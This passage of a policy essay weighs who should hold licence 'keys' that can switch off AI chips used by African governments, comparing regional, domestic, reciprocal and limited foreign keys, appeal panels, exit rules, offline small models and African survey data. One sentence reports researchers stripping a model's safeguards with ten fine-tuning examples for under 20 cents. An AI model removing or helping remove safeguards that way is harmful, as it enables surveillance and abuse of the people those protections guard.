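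Domestic institutions can oversee digital systems well. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election after the election commission failed to give it full access to the servers that handled the results. In 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of a digital identity card because the government had not properly assessed the risk to people's data.

The problem is that keyholders can be coerced or replaced. Burundi's Constitutional Court approved Nkurunziza's third term in 2015, and one of its senior judges fled the country, saying that his colleagues had received death threats. A president who can dismiss judges, as Tunisia's did with 57 of them, can also appoint replacements who will sign whatever he wants. Soldiers could also force the keyholders to sign.

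A new agency with a key to the government's computers might begin with no more public trust than election commissions have. In surveys of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025, 74 percent of respondents supported choosing leaders through elections, but only 38 percent trusted their election commission, according to Independent on Saturday's *Democracy still draws crowds in Africa* (2026). Across the 29 countries with comparable data, support for elections had fallen by 8 percentage points in a decade (Afrobarometer, 2026).

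A treaty could combine domestic and outside keys. It might let a regional keyholder refuse a licence only when a domestic court had found an abuse, which would leave the judgement with people who know the country. If the president captured the court, it would stop finding abuses, so the treaty could also make a mass dismissal of judges sufficient grounds for refusal. Outsiders could verify such dismissals much more easily than secret surveillance, because governments usually have to announce whom they have dismissed.

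### Reciprocal keys

A regional or domestic key would leave the compute in Virginia under American control alone. With reciprocal keys, India, Brazil and Nigeria would hold some of the keys to American data centres, and the United States would hold some of the keys to theirs. If the United States threatened Nigeria's licences in a trade dispute, Nigeria and its partners could threaten to refuse licences for American data centres.

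This is closer than a one-way veto to the equal and reciprocal terms that Ypi thinks colonialism denies. It also fits what many Africans want from international bodies generally. Afrobarometer's *African insights 2026* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents across 38 countries said African states should have more influence in organisations such as the UN.

But reciprocity between governments might not make citizens freer. Zimbabwe's president would get a say over hospitals in Ohio, and could offer Washington his vote if it stayed silent about his police. Requiring several states to refuse together would make blackmail harder, but would also leave each poorer state with less protection against American pressure.

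It is hard to see why rich countries would accept such an arrangement. Gomes argues that leading AI states might agree to verification hardware because the alternative is a confusing mix of national rules, and chipmakers would rather build to one standard. That is a plausible reason to let others check American chips, but it doesn't explain why rich countries would also give them the power to stop the chips from running.

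Gomes also draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and in return the nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. More than half a century later, all five nuclear states in the treaty still have their weapons, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. Poorer countries would have good reason to demand their keys to American compute before giving up anything.

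The best reason for rich countries to share keys is that they may need other countries' cooperation. A worldwide limit on dangerous AI would fail if developers could move to a country that had not signed, so any state able to host a large data centre could ask for a key as a condition of joining. Malaysia, which packages and tests roughly 13 percent of the world's chips, would have more bargaining power than Malawi. Americans who feared a future president might also want some keys held abroad. But MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches shared with eight close allies, and sharing them with India and Nigeria would be harder still.

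A weaker version might be achievable, in which rich countries accept the same rules, public records and inspectors as everyone else but give no one the power to shut off their compute. This would reduce the double standard, though Kenya would still be the only side that could lose its compute.

### Limits on a foreign key

If a foreign government or coalition holds the key, a treaty can restrict its use. The treaty could permit refusal only for grave abuses, such as preparations for mass killing or the surveillance of opposition candidates, and not over trade, debt or foreign policy. Gomes would require approval from several parties for any use of the power, tamper-evident records of each decision, and rules that expire unless the parties renew them. He would also give civil society groups formal seats and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body.

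Suppose the keyholder believed that Kenya's police were using a licensed cluster to track opposition candidates. It would publish its reasons for refusing to keep licensing the cluster, and Kenya and the affected hospitals could answer them before an appeal panel. The chips would keep running for perhaps 30 days while the panel decided. During a massacre, the refusal could take effect immediately, but it would lapse after a week unless the panel confirmed it. Kenyan journalists should also be able to complain to the panel that the keyholder was ignoring an abuse, since a host government will complain only about refusals.

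The panel's ruling would have to take effect on the chips. In Petrie's design, the authoriser signs a new random number for each licence, so the keyholder could not give the panel signed licences in advance. The panel would need its own signing key, and the manufacturer would have to build chips that accepted a licence from either holder. The chips would stop only if both refused, so a foreign keyholder that lost an appeal could not shut them down by ignoring the ruling.

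There is a precedent for adding appeals to such a power. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on a Saudi businessman's assets because he had had no proper chance to answer the evidence against him. The EU had frozen them because a UN committee had put him on its al-Qaeda list. The next year, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the committee unanimously overrules it or a member refers the case to the full council. Powerful states gave up some control over the list, but only after courts had made the old system hard to defend.

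These limits would make the power less arbitrary, which answers much of Pettit's objection. The power would still be unequal, since Kenya would be subject to a foreign-held key and the keyholder's country would not. The limits would also slow the keyholder down, and some governments could do great harm in 30 days.

The right to leave is harder to arrange, because leaving ends foreign control over a country but also removes restraints on its ruler. The governments most eager to leave may also be the least representative, as with the three unelected juntas that took their countries out of ECOWAS.

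A long notice period would protect a president's opponents for longer. But if it lasted five years, a newly elected government that had campaigned on leaving might remain subject to the key for its whole term.

The rules of the International Criminal Court suggest a partial solution. A country can leave the court on a year's notice, but the court keeps its authority over crimes committed there during membership. Burundi gave notice in 2016, and judges authorised an investigation two days before it left. A chip treaty could likewise keep a particular data centre under the key until the panel had settled any complaint filed before the country left. That would stop a ruler from escaping a case already under way, but it would not cover abuses that began afterwards.

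### Small models that nobody abroad can revoke

Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, proposes running the most important services without a foreign account or licence server that could be suspended. A health worker in Malawi, for instance, can run a small, downloaded model on a phone. One such small model is InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained from scratch for five African languages, including Swahili and Hausa. Its 400 million parameters take up 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a fairly ordinary phone can store it.

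A model that runs on a user's own device also limits the host government's power to cut off access. When Uganda suspended public internet access before its 2026 election, most Ugandans would have lost access to a chatbot on an American server, but anyone with a model already on their phone could have kept using it.

Vota accepts that this does not end dependence. Lelapa rents its accelerators overseas, and base models, chips and security updates still come from abroad. But a country would risk missing the next improvement rather than losing a service it already relied on, and that risk is easier to plan for. Small models are also much less capable than the best ones, and existing models meaningfully support only about 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

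Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a secret police force either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. They did this through a commercial service as well as with downloaded weights, so banning open models would not remove the problem. Sorting intercepted text messages is also fairly easy and may not require removing any safeguards.

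A government could therefore accept a key only for large clusters and leave small models without one. Clinics would then keep basic services during a dispute, while a ruler who wanted to transcribe every phone call in the country might still need licensed machines. This division will probably protect citizens less over time, because surveillance that takes a large cluster today may soon run on a few unlicensed servers. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

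### Whose consent counts

Citizens would have to live with these treaties, and the best public evidence on what they think comes from a question Afrobarometer put to almost 54,000 people in 36 African countries in 2014 and 2015. It offered them two statements. One was that governments "have a duty to try to guarantee free elections" and stop human rights abuses elsewhere in their region, for example with sanctions, political pressure or armed force. The other was that each country should respect the others' independence and let them decide how to govern themselves.

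Olapade, Selormey and Gninafon (2016), in *Regional integration for Africa*, report that 58 percent chose independence and 34 percent chose the duty to protect. The rest chose neither or did not know. More people preferred independence in every region:

| Region | Duty to protect elections and rights | Respect for independence |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 40% | 55% |
| East Africa | 36% | 54% |
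| Southern Africa | 33% | 59% |
| North Africa | 25% | 63% |
| Central Africa | 23% | 63% |

Burkina Faso was the only country where a majority, 66 percent, chose the duty to protect. Outside pressure had helped resolve a crisis there in 2015, so people may judge intervention partly by their own experience of it. A junta took the country out of ECOWAS less than a decade later.

These appear to be the latest published results for this question, and they are more than ten years old. In newer surveys on related subjects, from 2024 and 2025, 55 percent of people in 38 countries considered the AU's influence on their country positive, and 56 percent thought the same of their regional organisation. The figures were 41 percent for their former coloniser, 52 percent for the United States and 62 percent for China. An African keyholder might therefore be more welcome than France or Britain, but China's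 popularity suggests that Africans do not object to outside influence as such.

Views also depend on who would be harmed. In 2022, 72 percent of Togolese supported ECOWAS sanctions on neighbouring countries after coups (Togo First's *West Africa* (2022)), and sanctions on Mali did not close shops in Togo. In an earlier survey of 18 countries, half of respondents opposed making foreign aid conditional on democracy and human rights (Afrobarometer (2021)).

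These results don't show that Africans would oppose a key. The 2014 question combined diplomatic pressure with military force, and some people who opposed an invasion might accept the refusal of a chip licence. The question also covered a duty towards neighbouring countries, and a Ugandan could reasonably oppose sending her army to Burundi but welcome Kenya's help against her own president. Still, the results make it hard to claim that Africans generally want outsiders to protect them.

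A government that signs a chip treaty should therefore ask its own citizens whether they accept foreign authority over the chips, ideally in a referendum before the chips arrive and again at each renewal. In a dictatorship, outsiders may have only surveys and the views of exiles and opposition groups, which are poor substitutes. An honest majority vote settles the question for the people as a whole, but a majority might refuse a key that would protect a persecuted minority, and it cannot consent to abuse on that minority's behalf.

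### How the designs compare

The scores in the table are rough judgements. Protection is how well an arrangement would restrain a ruler who abuses AI, consent is how far the people affected could agree to it and control it, and feasibility is the chance of setting it up within about ten years. Keys built into chips score poorly on feasibility partly because, as Ansari finds, the hardware most needed for multilateral agreements is also the least mature.

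| Design | Protection | Consent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional key | Low to medium: neighbours may act against an isolated ruler but tend to protect each other | Medium: members share the power, but presidents cast the votes | Low: it needs new chips and expertise that many members lack |
| Domestic keys | Medium with independent courts, low once a ruler captures them | High: citizens' own institutions decide | High: a law can require approval for police use of existing state computers |
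| Reciprocal keys | Low to medium: they would also restrain rich countries' rulers, but autocrats would hold keys | Medium: states have equal terms, but citizens depend on their governments | Very low: rich countries have little reason to accept |
| Foreign key with limits | Medium: a ruler cannot seize it, but the holder may not act and the ruler may leave | Medium if voters approve and renew it, low if outsiders impose it | Low to medium: appeals have precedents, but the chips do not exist |
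| Small local models | Very low against misuse, though they help citizens during an internet shutdown | High: people choose and keep their own models | High: they run on ordinary phones and computers now |
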